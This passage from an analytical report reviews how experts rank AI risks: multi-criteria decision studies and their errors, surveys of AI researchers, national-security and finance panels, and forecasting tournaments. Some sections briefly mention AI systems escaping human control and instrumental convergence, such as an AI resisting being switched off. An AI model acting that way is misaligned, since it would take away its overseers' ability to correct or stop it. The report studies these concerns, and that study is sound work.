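Researchers have applied several of these methods to AI, mostly in particular industries. Venugopal, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI adoption challenges in healthcare using a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making approach*, asked 15 experts about 15 obstacles to using AI that predicts patients' health risks. Five of the experts were health practitioners, six were AI researchers or data scientists and four worked in policy and regulation. Some obstacles, such as bias and loss of privacy, are also risks to patients, while others, such as cost, are business problems.

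The experts compared five groups of obstacles in pairs and then the obstacles within each group. Multiplying the two sets of weights gave the ranking:

| Obstacle | Weight | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and protection | 0.142 | 1 |
| Data quality and completeness | 0.136 | 2 |
| Algorithmic bias and fairness | 0.122 | 3 |
| Transparency and explainability | 0.106 | 4 |
| Leadership and strategy | 0.095 | 5 |
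| Resistance to the technology | 0.038 | 15 |

The researchers raised and lowered the weights of the five groups by 10 and 20 percent, which is more testing than many such studies include, and the same two groups stayed on top. But the 15 published AHP weights add up to 1.22, when they should add up to 1. The order could still be right if the same error inflated every weight, but readers can't check this from the study.

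Mohamed, Al-Mhdawi and colleagues surveyed 80 UK construction professionals about 30 risks of using generative AI to manage risk in sustainable construction projects (*An Analytical Framework for Evaluating Generative Intelligence Risks in Sustainable Construction*). Fewer than one in ten described themselves as experienced with generative AI. Respondents rated each risk from 1 to 5 on questions about probability, impact and detectability, and the researchers used 550 if-then rules, rather than weights, to combine the average answers into a score. Human error scored highest (3.64), followed by unavailable data (3.63), insufficient training (3.61), and biased data and data breaches (both 3.59). The lowest score was 3.11, so all 30 risks fell within about half a point of each other.

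Under the rules, most of the answers seem to have had little effect on the final scores. In 21 of the 30 rows, the final score matches, to two decimal places, the average answer to one question, labelled "ea", which appears to be about the availability of expertise. That question counts toward both probability and detectability. So the ranking is close to a ranking on that question alone, and the severity of the harm hardly affects it.

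Mohamed's team also tested the result by changing each input by 10 percent. The final scores moved by 6 to 6.5 percent and the order stayed the same. For the top risk, 6 percent is about 0.22 points, more than the gap between first and fourteenth place. The order could have stayed the same only if the scores rose or fell together, so the test shows little about what would happen if the experts had misjudged only one risk.

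*Decision Matrix for Prioritizing Generative AI Risks in Higher Education* used AHP to rank 24 risks for universities. It took its criteria and severity scales from 29 published sources, and its abstract mentions no expert panel and no test of other weights. Academic integrity got 29 percent of the weight, data protection and bias 19 percent each, misinformation and student disengagement 12 percent each, and transparency and dependency 8 percent. The abstract lists integrity and data protection as the top priorities, with misinformation and disengagement in a second tier. It describes bias separately as "structurally important", although bias has the same weight as data protection, so the tiers don't follow from the weights alone.

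### Rank reversal

Adding a hazard to a list can change the order of the existing hazards, even if nobody changes a score. This is called rank reversal. In the invented example, suppose the weights are 0.4 for likelihood, 0.4 for severity and 0.2 for difficulty. The organisers rank the three hazards with TOPSIS and then add AI-written spam, which scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for both severity and difficulty.

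| | Score without spam | Score with spam |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | 0.56 (first) | 0.53 (third) |
| Biased hiring | 0.55 (second) | 0.56 (second) |
| Help with biological weapons | 0.46 (third) | 0.59 (first) |
| AI-written spam | | 0.41 (fourth) |

Spam comes last, but adding it to the list moves weapons from last place to first. Spam's low severity moves the bottom extreme further from weapons, and its high likelihood enlarges the likelihood column's divisor, so each point of likelihood counts for less. An organiser could therefore put weapons first by adding a nuisance to the list, without changing any expert's answers. AHP in its original form has a similar weakness because the hazards' scores are shares of a fixed total, so a new hazard reduces the share of each existing one.

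If every hazard is measured against fixed points, adding a new one cannot affect the others' scores. TOPSIS meets this condition when it uses the ends of the scale, 1 and 5, as its extremes and rescales the scores by the same range. A plain weighted sum of scores on a written scale does too.

### Value choices in the weights

Weights express values, though writing them as decimals can make them look like measurements. Asking experts whether severity is more important than likelihood makes little sense until they know what range each scale covers. Severity deserves far more weight if its scale runs from a nuisance to a million deaths than if it runs from a nuisance to a few injuries. A better question is whether moving a hazard from the bottom to the top of the severity scale matters more than the same move on the likelihood scale.

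The direction of each criterion is also a choice. The example ranks hazards higher when they are harder to mitigate, which suits a research funder looking for unsolved problems but not a regulator looking for easy fixes. Reversing the difficulty scores, so that 3, 4 and 2 become 3, 2 and 4, ties hiring with fraud at 3.7 under the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 weights.

*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* suggests deriving weights by recording which AI outputs human reviewers accept or reject and fitting a regression to their decisions. The weights then reflect what the reviewers care about in practice, but they also preserve any bad habits. Most AI hazards have too few recorded decisions for this method.

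The main reply to this objection is sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the ranking with other weights and publishing the results. In the example, if difficulty stays at 0.2 and likelihood and severity share the remaining 0.8, fraud ranks first as long as likelihood gets more than about 0.37. Below that, weapons rank first. This is much more informative than a single ranking, because two officials who disagree about the order can see that they disagree about how much severity should count.

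A sensitivity test has to cover the weights that people actually defend. In the example, fraud stays in first place when any one of the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 weights is raised or lowered by 20 percent and the others are rescaled, so its top place is robust by the standard that Venugopal and colleagues used. But fraud comes last under the AHP weights, which come from an expert whose answers easily pass the consistency test.

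### Risks that cause one another

All these formulas score AI risks one at a time, although many share causes or lead to one another. When scoring a risk, some panelists in the 272-expert study counted the other risks it causes and some did not.

DEMATEL uses experts' ratings of how strongly each item influences every other item to calculate which items are mostly causes and which are mostly effects. Venugopal and colleagues collected these ratings from the same 15 experts. The poor connection between hospital computer systems ranked 13th by AHP weight but was the fourth-strongest cause, and lack of AI governance ranked 7th by weight but was the third-strongest cause. A hospital that worked down the AHP list would therefore reach both late. Because every influence that one item exerts is received by another, the differences between influence exerted and influence received should add up to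 zero across all items, but the published differences add up to 0.89.

In *Navigating ethical minefields*, Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra (2025) used a related method. They asked 15 AI developers, 15 users and 15 policymakers to judge how 14 risks of generative AI influence one another, which takes up to 182 judgments per person. The three groups differed most over adversarial prompts (inputs designed to trick a model), biased data and biased outputs. The researchers sorted the risks into four zones by how much they drive or depend on others, instead of producing a single ranking. The zones are more useful for deciding where to intervene, but people can be as wrong about causes as about severity.

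### Tiers instead of ranks

When scores are as close as those in the construction study, a report can group risks into a few tiers without ranking the risks within each tier. This avoids suggesting that a risk scored 3.64 is meaningfully worse than one scored 3.63. However, two risks on either side of a tier boundary may have scores closer to each other than to any others in their own tiers.

Tiers also work badly for a hazard whose place depends on the method. The invented hazards get these ranks under five of the calculations above:

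| Calculation | Fraud | Hiring | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood times severity | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Product of all three scores | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weighted sum (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| TOPSIS (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weighted sum with AHP weights | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Hiring always ranks first or second, so a middle or upper tier describes it fairly. Weapons rank either first or last, so a middle tier would misrepresent all five results. Organisers who don't want a low likelihood to offset mass deaths can add a rule, such as separately reviewing any hazard that scores 5 for severity, whatever its total. The rule is itself a value judgment, but readers can see it and argue with it.

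## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of the question

The two largest surveys of AI researchers produced very different figures on catastrophic risk, mostly because they asked different questions, though a smaller part of the gap may come from who replied. In the first, from October 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave advanced AI at least a 10 percent chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the second, from mid-2024, about 3 percent said that this kind of catastrophe was what worried them most about AI. Both surveys questioned people only once, so respondents did not see each other's reasons, as members of a Delphi panel would.

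### A closed list of eleven scenarios

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version October 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. To keep the survey short, the team gave many questions only to random subsets of respondents. One subset of 1,345 people rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. This table lists the scenarios from most to least extreme concern.

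| | Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| 4 | AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
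| 6 | Biased AI makes unjust situations worse | over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | over 30% |
| 8 | People spend time with AI instead of with each other | over 30% |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals gain power and reduce the human role in decisions | over 30% |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | over 30% |

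Grace and colleagues point out that a high rating could mean a scenario is especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that their data cannot distinguish these. Deepfakes were already spreading in 2023, so a respondent could rate them highly because the harm was certain, without thinking them the worst scenario on the list. The seventh scenario would be far worse, but many respondents may doubt that it will happen. False information ranked lower in the 272-expert Delphi study, which asked about severity.

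The list also limits which risks can rank highest. It has no entry for privacy or fraud. Respondents could add a scenario of their own, but only 115 did, and three-quarters of those thought their scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### Four ways to ask about extinction

The survey asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. It asked every respondent to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median share for the worst outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Each respondent also got one of three other questions, chosen at random, that asked about the worst outcomes more directly.

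| What the question asked about | Gave it at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run result, assuming such machines exist | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 51% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the last event in the table cannot be more likely than the second, yet more people gave it a probability of at least 10 percent. The four-point gap could be chance, since different people answered the two questions. The ten-point gap between the last two rows is too large to be chance. The time limit explains some of it, and naming a cause may also make a disaster easier to imagine.

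The cutoff is "at least" 10 percent in the paper's abstract but "greater than" 10 percent in its section on the three direct questions. People tend to give round numbers, and if many answered exactly 10 percent, the two cutoffs would give quite different shares of respondents.

Other changes of wording had larger effects. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability of reaching it by a given year. The forecast for a 50 percent chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite work by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from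 AI were nearly a million times lower when the form gave the odds of some rare events as examples.

Grace and colleagues see these effects as a sign that their respondents do not forecast accurately across the range of questions. The 38 to 51 percent range is therefore weak evidence of how likely extinction is, though it shows that a large minority of the respondents, or about half, take the possibility seriously.

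### One open question

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticised the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had special access to the future. Their team at University College London (UCL) did not ask for probabilities in its own survey. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv since 2020, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer.

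The team first tried software that sorts text into topics, but it didn't help, so they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team reduced these to 51, including one for answers that didn't fit elsewhere, and then assigned every answer up to three categories. The most common themes are shown below, with some less common ones for comparison.

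| | Theme | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious use | 10.6% |
| 2 | Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| 3 | Misinformation | 8.8% |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| 5 | Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| 6 | General effects on society | 5.2% |
| 7 | Hype | 5.1% |
| 8 | Bias | 4.5% |
| 12 | Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| 13 | Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| 16 | Existential risk | 3.4% |

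An open question can turn up worries that a closed list leaves out. In the UCL survey, about one answer in ten concerned hype or the public's misunderstanding of AI, neither of which is among the eleven AI Impacts scenarios. The worry about misunderstanding also appeared in the AI Impacts survey. When AI Impacts asked 671 of its respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55 percent said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

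When a survey asks an open question, the ranking of the answers depends on how the coders define the categories. They coded "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but coded an answer that AGI (artificial general intelligence) is coming and "we are not ready in terms of safety" as safety. Alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment and existential risk together make up 12 percent of the answers, or slightly less if some answers fell into two of them. Merging these five categories might have put them at the top of the table. But a team might equally have merged the categories about use, as nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

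Some answers were also hard to categorize. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands" as its example of misuse, but that answer could equally be classed as malicious use. Karanam, the main coder, writes that subjective judgment shaped the categories and that few people who mentioned misuse gave a specific case. Those who didn't may have meant anything from cheating on homework to building a bioweapon. The paper reports no check of how often a second coder would have chosen the same categories.

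The UCL survey also asked the same people about a closed list of possible harms, taken from a survey of the British public. Their top three from the list were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the open answers, misinformation stayed near the top, but privacy got 4.0 percent, security 1.2 percent, training data 1.1 percent and fraud 0.9 percent. Evidently, many researchers agree that these are harms when they see them on a list but don't think of them first. Misinformation is the only worry that ranks near the top in both surveys, whatever the question format.

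### Worrying most and worrying at all

Suppose 100 researchers each think AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, but all of them worry more about deepfakes, which they see every week. All 100 would count as taking extinction seriously in a survey of probabilities, but none would name it in a survey of greatest worries, even though their views were the same in both.

In a survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts described an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

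According to the subtitle of Karanam's article, the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. The open question shows only that few researchers put the threat first, and Karanam adds that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. In the AI Impacts survey, a catastrophe caused by an AI with badly set goals came seventh of eleven concerns, so the 38 to 51 percent doesn't prove that researchers fear extinction most. The two surveys mostly agree on the order of concerns.

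Respondents' beliefs about where AI is going also matter. In the UCL survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed, though the team did not define AGI. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. A sample with more respondents who think AGI is inevitable would produce a different ranking, even with the same question and the same coders.

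### Who replied

Grace and colleagues' AI Impacts survey received responses from 15 percent of the people contacted. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent for their UCL survey, but that counts everyone who started it. Only 5.3 percent finished, and the 4,260 respondents in the analysis are 4.3 percent of those invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, puts the UCL rate at 4 percent and calls the AI Impacts method substantially stronger than is typical for surveys of this kind. That claim is reasonable as far as response rates go. AI Impacts paid its respondents, which raised participation, while UCL offered nothing.

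A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. If researchers who give extinction at least a 10 percent chance were twice as likely to reply as the others, the 38 percent among AI Impacts respondents would correspond to 23 percent of everyone invited. If they were half as likely to reply, it would be 55 percent. These unknown reply rates may therefore be the survey's largest source of uncertainty, since the random error on 2,700 answers is only about two percentage points. The same kind of bias could not by itself explain the difference between the two surveys. If people whose main worry is existential risk had been half as likely as others to answer the UCL survey, their true share would still be under 7 percent.

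Grace's team looked for such a bias. The invitation gave few clues about the survey's subject, which made it harder for people with strong views to select themselves. Only 10 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so committed campaigners did not dominate the sample. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk did give higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, so a sample with more senior researchers would probably have given a similar figure.

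AI Impacts invited authors from leading technical venues, while the UCL list included scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of the UCL respondents said their job mostly involved AI. The UCL survey was available only in English, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that it has some self-selection bias but don't estimate its size.

### Criticism of the AI Impacts survey

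Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers after headlines in January 2024 reported a 5 percent chance of human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and objected that some required respondents to assume that machines could outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

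The objection about the assumption is fair, but it applies to only one of the four extinction questions. That question produced the lowest share, 38 percent, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the result. Van Erven's point is stronger, because two people who both answer 10 percent may be imagining entirely different events. Still, the only question that specified a cause, loss of control, produced the highest share, so vague wording may make the answers hard to interpret without making them more alarming.

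Other critics pointed to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it, and AI Impacts has had other funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI were uncomfortable that extinction was getting attention at the expense of other issues. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers from those conferences might well have ranked bias higher than sixth.

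Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Grace also mentioned having written a well-known set of counterarguments to the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct, and said that colleagues at AI Impacts held more varied beliefs than outsiders think. The team had also tried to address earlier criticism by inviting more people from more venues. The sponsor can still influence what gets asked, but has less influence over the answers. The journal version gives the questions and the reasons for them, and the anonymised data are public, so critics can test for a suspected bias.

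O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL also had a point of view. They wrote the question that produced the 3 percent figure, and they present that figure as a corrective to long-term, speculative fears. Dietterich's more basic criticism applies to both surveys. Neither asked respondents to support their answers with a risk analysis, and Dietterich doubts that most of them did one.

### Whether opinion has moved since 2023

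The AI Impacts series is the best source on change over time because the team repeated its questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent all three times, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who gave it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The 2023 survey covered four more venues, but people from the original two answered much like the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the fall. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. The median chance given to an extremely good outcome fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022 and 2023.

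Asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent of respondents in 2023 chose slower, 27 percent the current speed and 39 percent faster. In the 2024 UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that people who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. So the mix of beliefs in a sample can also change the result on speed.

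*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This share is well above the 35 percent of 2023, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general. A researcher might want to slow the development of a few companies' largest models and still welcome faster progress on medical imaging.

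A different mix of respondents could also have produced the rise. If 35 percent of researchers wanted a slowdown and they were about 1.9 times as likely to reply as other researchers, they would make up half of the respondents. Response rates in the earlier surveys were low enough to allow this. The two figures could show a trend only if the surveys put the same question to similar samples and had similar response rates.

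There are other signs that opinion has moved, at least in some places. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Surveys of published authors may easily miss these employees. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an autumn 2026 poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that AI is developing too fast.

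The employees' statement is a petition, however, so everyone who signed it agreed with it. It does not show how many colleagues read it and declined to sign. The signers also asked for the ability to slow down later, which a researcher could support without wanting a slowdown now.

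## Where fields of expertise disagree

AI researchers are not the only group that can claim expertise on AI risk. Security officials worry more about attackers, and finance economists worry more about the money going into the industry. These differences arise partly because organisers usually ask each profession about its own subject. Few researchers have asked several kinds of expert the same questions, which is necessary to tell how much of the difference comes from the professions themselves.

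### National-security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 US practitioners, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Eighty-seven percent worked or had worked in the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security.

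| Threat | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation and manipulation | 51% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 39% |
| People gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

The 272-expert Delphi panel also ranked weapons and cyberattacks first, followed by power centralisation and then disinformation. Power centralisation is not among the practitioners' four leading threats. The wording may explain this, since a question about threats to US national security directs attention to foreign adversaries and away from possible harm by American companies or officials. "Adversarial misuse" also combines several hazards in one option, so votes for them are counted together. All respondents also saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

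The sample probably leans towards people who are concerned about AI. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and their suggestions, and paid 150 dollars for a completed survey. The researchers acknowledge that this probably over-represents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also organized a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

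Respondents' estimates of catastrophe are hard to reconcile. The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. The web summary, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), specifies that people would have no way to regain control. It also presents the median as a share of respondents, stating that 33 percent expected this to happen. It reports that 40 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050, so the median for that must be below 5 percent. Either many respondents can imagine a permanent loss of control that kills fewer than 10 million people, or they did not compare their two answers.

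### Cyber, nuclear and biological specialists

Respondents could also answer optional sections on particular fields. The cyber and nuclear sections each had 42 respondents, and the chemical and biological weapons section had 25.

In the cyber section, 70 percent of respondents ranked the speed of AI-driven attacks among the top three challenges, 68 percent chose the lower barrier for unskilled attackers, and 57 percent chose the volume of attacks. Fifty-two percent rated AI-assisted discovery and use of software flaws a critical risk, while 35 percent gave that rating to AI-amplified social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Several respondents wrote that AI exploiting old weaknesses faster, especially at small water and power utilities, was a greater danger than new kinds of attack.

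Respondents to the nuclear section mostly feared an accident, such as a false warning during a crisis, whereas respondents across the whole survey ranked deliberate misuse first. Sixty-two percent of the nuclear respondents put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three risks, and the same share included automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, in this case under time pressure. Limited transparency followed at 52 percent.

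This contrast suggests, but does not show, that cyber and nuclear specialists would rank the same risks differently. The nuclear section asked about AI inside nuclear weapons systems, where error is an obvious danger. Respondents also chose which sections to answer and could answer more than one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the cyber group as mostly cybersecurity experts, but only 16 percent of participants, about 18 people, gave cybersecurity as a primary area of expertise.

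The biological section shows disagreement within one field. Seventy percent thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of bioweapons or will do so within two to three years. In their comments, most accepted that AI can design pathogens. Some found this alarming, while others argued that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen is the real obstacle. They also disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes were the greater threat. Because there were only 25 people, their arguments are more useful than the percentages.

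### Finance economists

In September 2026, public debate turned to whether AI might kill everyone, after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic said they believed the risk was real. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column from a research centre at the University of Chicago, reported that investors had different worries. They had first feared that AI would not work, then that it would work well enough to ruin software companies. By September they feared inflated share prices and circular financing, in which chip suppliers fund their own customers.

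The centre asked its panel of finance experts whether the money staked on AI endangers the wider economy, and whether the way money flows within the industry adds to the danger. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) printed three answers to each question. On the first, Steve Kaplan and Loretta Mester agreed that there was a risk and John Cochrane disagreed. On the second, Darrell Duffie agreed, Jonathan Parker disagreed and Campbell Harvey was uncertain. The magazine chose these six, so their answers don't show how the whole panel voted.

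The experts' reasons are more informative than a tally of their answers. Mester pointed to the rising debts of the largest AI companies, while Cochrane thought that shocks hitting many industries at once, such as war, were more dangerous than a bad bet in one. Duffie argued that circular financing makes the system more fragile because providers and users of funds depend on each other. Parker concluded that the same arrangement keeps losses inside the sector and away from banks and pension funds. Kaplan agreed that AI puts the economy at risk but considered the bet extremely favourable, given the expected benefits, so counting this answer as a vote for concern would misrepresent it.

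Clark Center Forum's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that 61 percent of the centre's panel were uncertain about a statement on how an AI-driven productivity boom in services would affect stock valuations, while 29 percent disagreed with it and 10 percent agreed. A ranking that dropped the uncertain answers would reflect the views of only 39 percent of the panel.

Respondents to other finance surveys also rank AI high among their concerns. Bursa's *The Biggest Risks to the US Economy in 2026* reports a mid-year survey by SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, in which 59 percent of chief economists at financial institutions named a correction in AI investment, more than named any other risk. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey, 87 percent of respondents named AI as a prominent risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May, according to *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* in the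 Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. The 87 percent combines concern about cyberattacks, which security practitioners share, with concern about two risks specific to finance, complex financing and a market fall if AI profits grow more slowly. The 151 business economists in NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) were optimistic about AI's effect on productivity but increasingly attentive to how companies finance its infrastructure.

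Neither the 24 risks in the Delphi study nor the eleven scenarios in the AI Impacts survey include a collapse in AI investment. An AI researcher could reasonably call this a financial risk, since it could happen without any AI system doing anything wrong. Here the professions disagree about what counts as an AI risk, before anyone has rated the risks.

If economists and AI experts answer the same questionnaire, differences in wording cannot explain their disagreements, although the choice of participants still can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes an exercise that collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 401 ordinary citizens, 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, and 38 forecasters with very accurate records.

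### Present harms and catastrophic risks

The best-known split among AI specialists is between researchers who study present social harms and those who study catastrophic risk. The first group, often called AI ethics, works on problems such as biased hiring tools, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers, and can usually point to victims. The second, often called AI safety, works on dangers that are mostly still ahead, such as AI systems escaping human control, so it has to argue from experiments and trends in what models can do. Ethics researchers often complain that talk of extinction distracts from people AI is already harming. Safety researchers answer that the first disaster could be irreversible, so society shouldn't wait for victims before acting.

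In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are, using 6,442 papers from twelve major machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, and about 5 percent of the papers accounted for over 85 percent of the links between the two.

The relative sizes of the two communities determine how striking the 80 percent figure is. If they were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would stay within one community. If one had 90 percent of the researchers, 82 percent would stay within one community by chance. The concentration of links in a few papers is better evidence of a divide. Co-authorship also doesn't directly measure beliefs, since two people can have the same concerns without ever writing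 a paper together.

The divide still matters when recruiting a panel, because an organiser who asks a few safety researchers to suggest colleagues will probably end up with more safety researchers. The same holds for ethics researchers.

### Familiarity and concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) examined whether differences in knowledge explain why experts disagree. Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to its arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters, one from experts who saw AI as a controllable tool and the other from experts who saw it as an agent that might become uncontrollable.

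In Field's survey, only 21 percent of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. An AI system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both do better with more computing power, so both might seek it. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Field concluded that better communication about AI safety should start with basic concepts.

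The same data also fit the opposite explanation, that low concern causes the unfamiliarity. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is far-fetched has little reason to read about it, and so never learns the term. In that case, teaching people the vocabulary would change few minds. Colleagues could also shape both, since people who work among safety researchers pick up their terms and their worries. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by surveying people only once.

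People can be concerned about catastrophic AI risks without knowing the term "instrumental convergence." In Field's survey, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks, and 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. At least 57 percent of the sample therefore agreed without having heard of it, though some may have known the idea under another name.

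An experiment could test whether unfamiliarity with a concept causes lower concern. The organisers would explain the concept to a random half of a panel and then ask everyone about their concern again. If concern rose only in that half, unfamiliarity would be at least part of the cause.

### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Most are generalists, so comparing them with specialists on the same questions shows what the specialists add, whether knowledge or bias. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of global disasters by 2100 and tried to persuade one another.

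| Event by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts' estimates were about eight times as high as the superforecasters' for extinction and nearly six times as high for the lesser catastrophe, and months of discussion did little to close the gap. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or so, which is weak evidence of skill at forecasting eight decades ahead. The experts had no comparable record, and people who choose to study AI risk were probably already worried about it.

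The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in spring 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. The researchers recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the two groups read and discussed each other's arguments and made forecasts.

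The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot have been the main reason for these sceptics' low concern, because weeks of exposure hardly changed it. However, they were unusual people, and an AI researcher who has never encountered the arguments might react more strongly.

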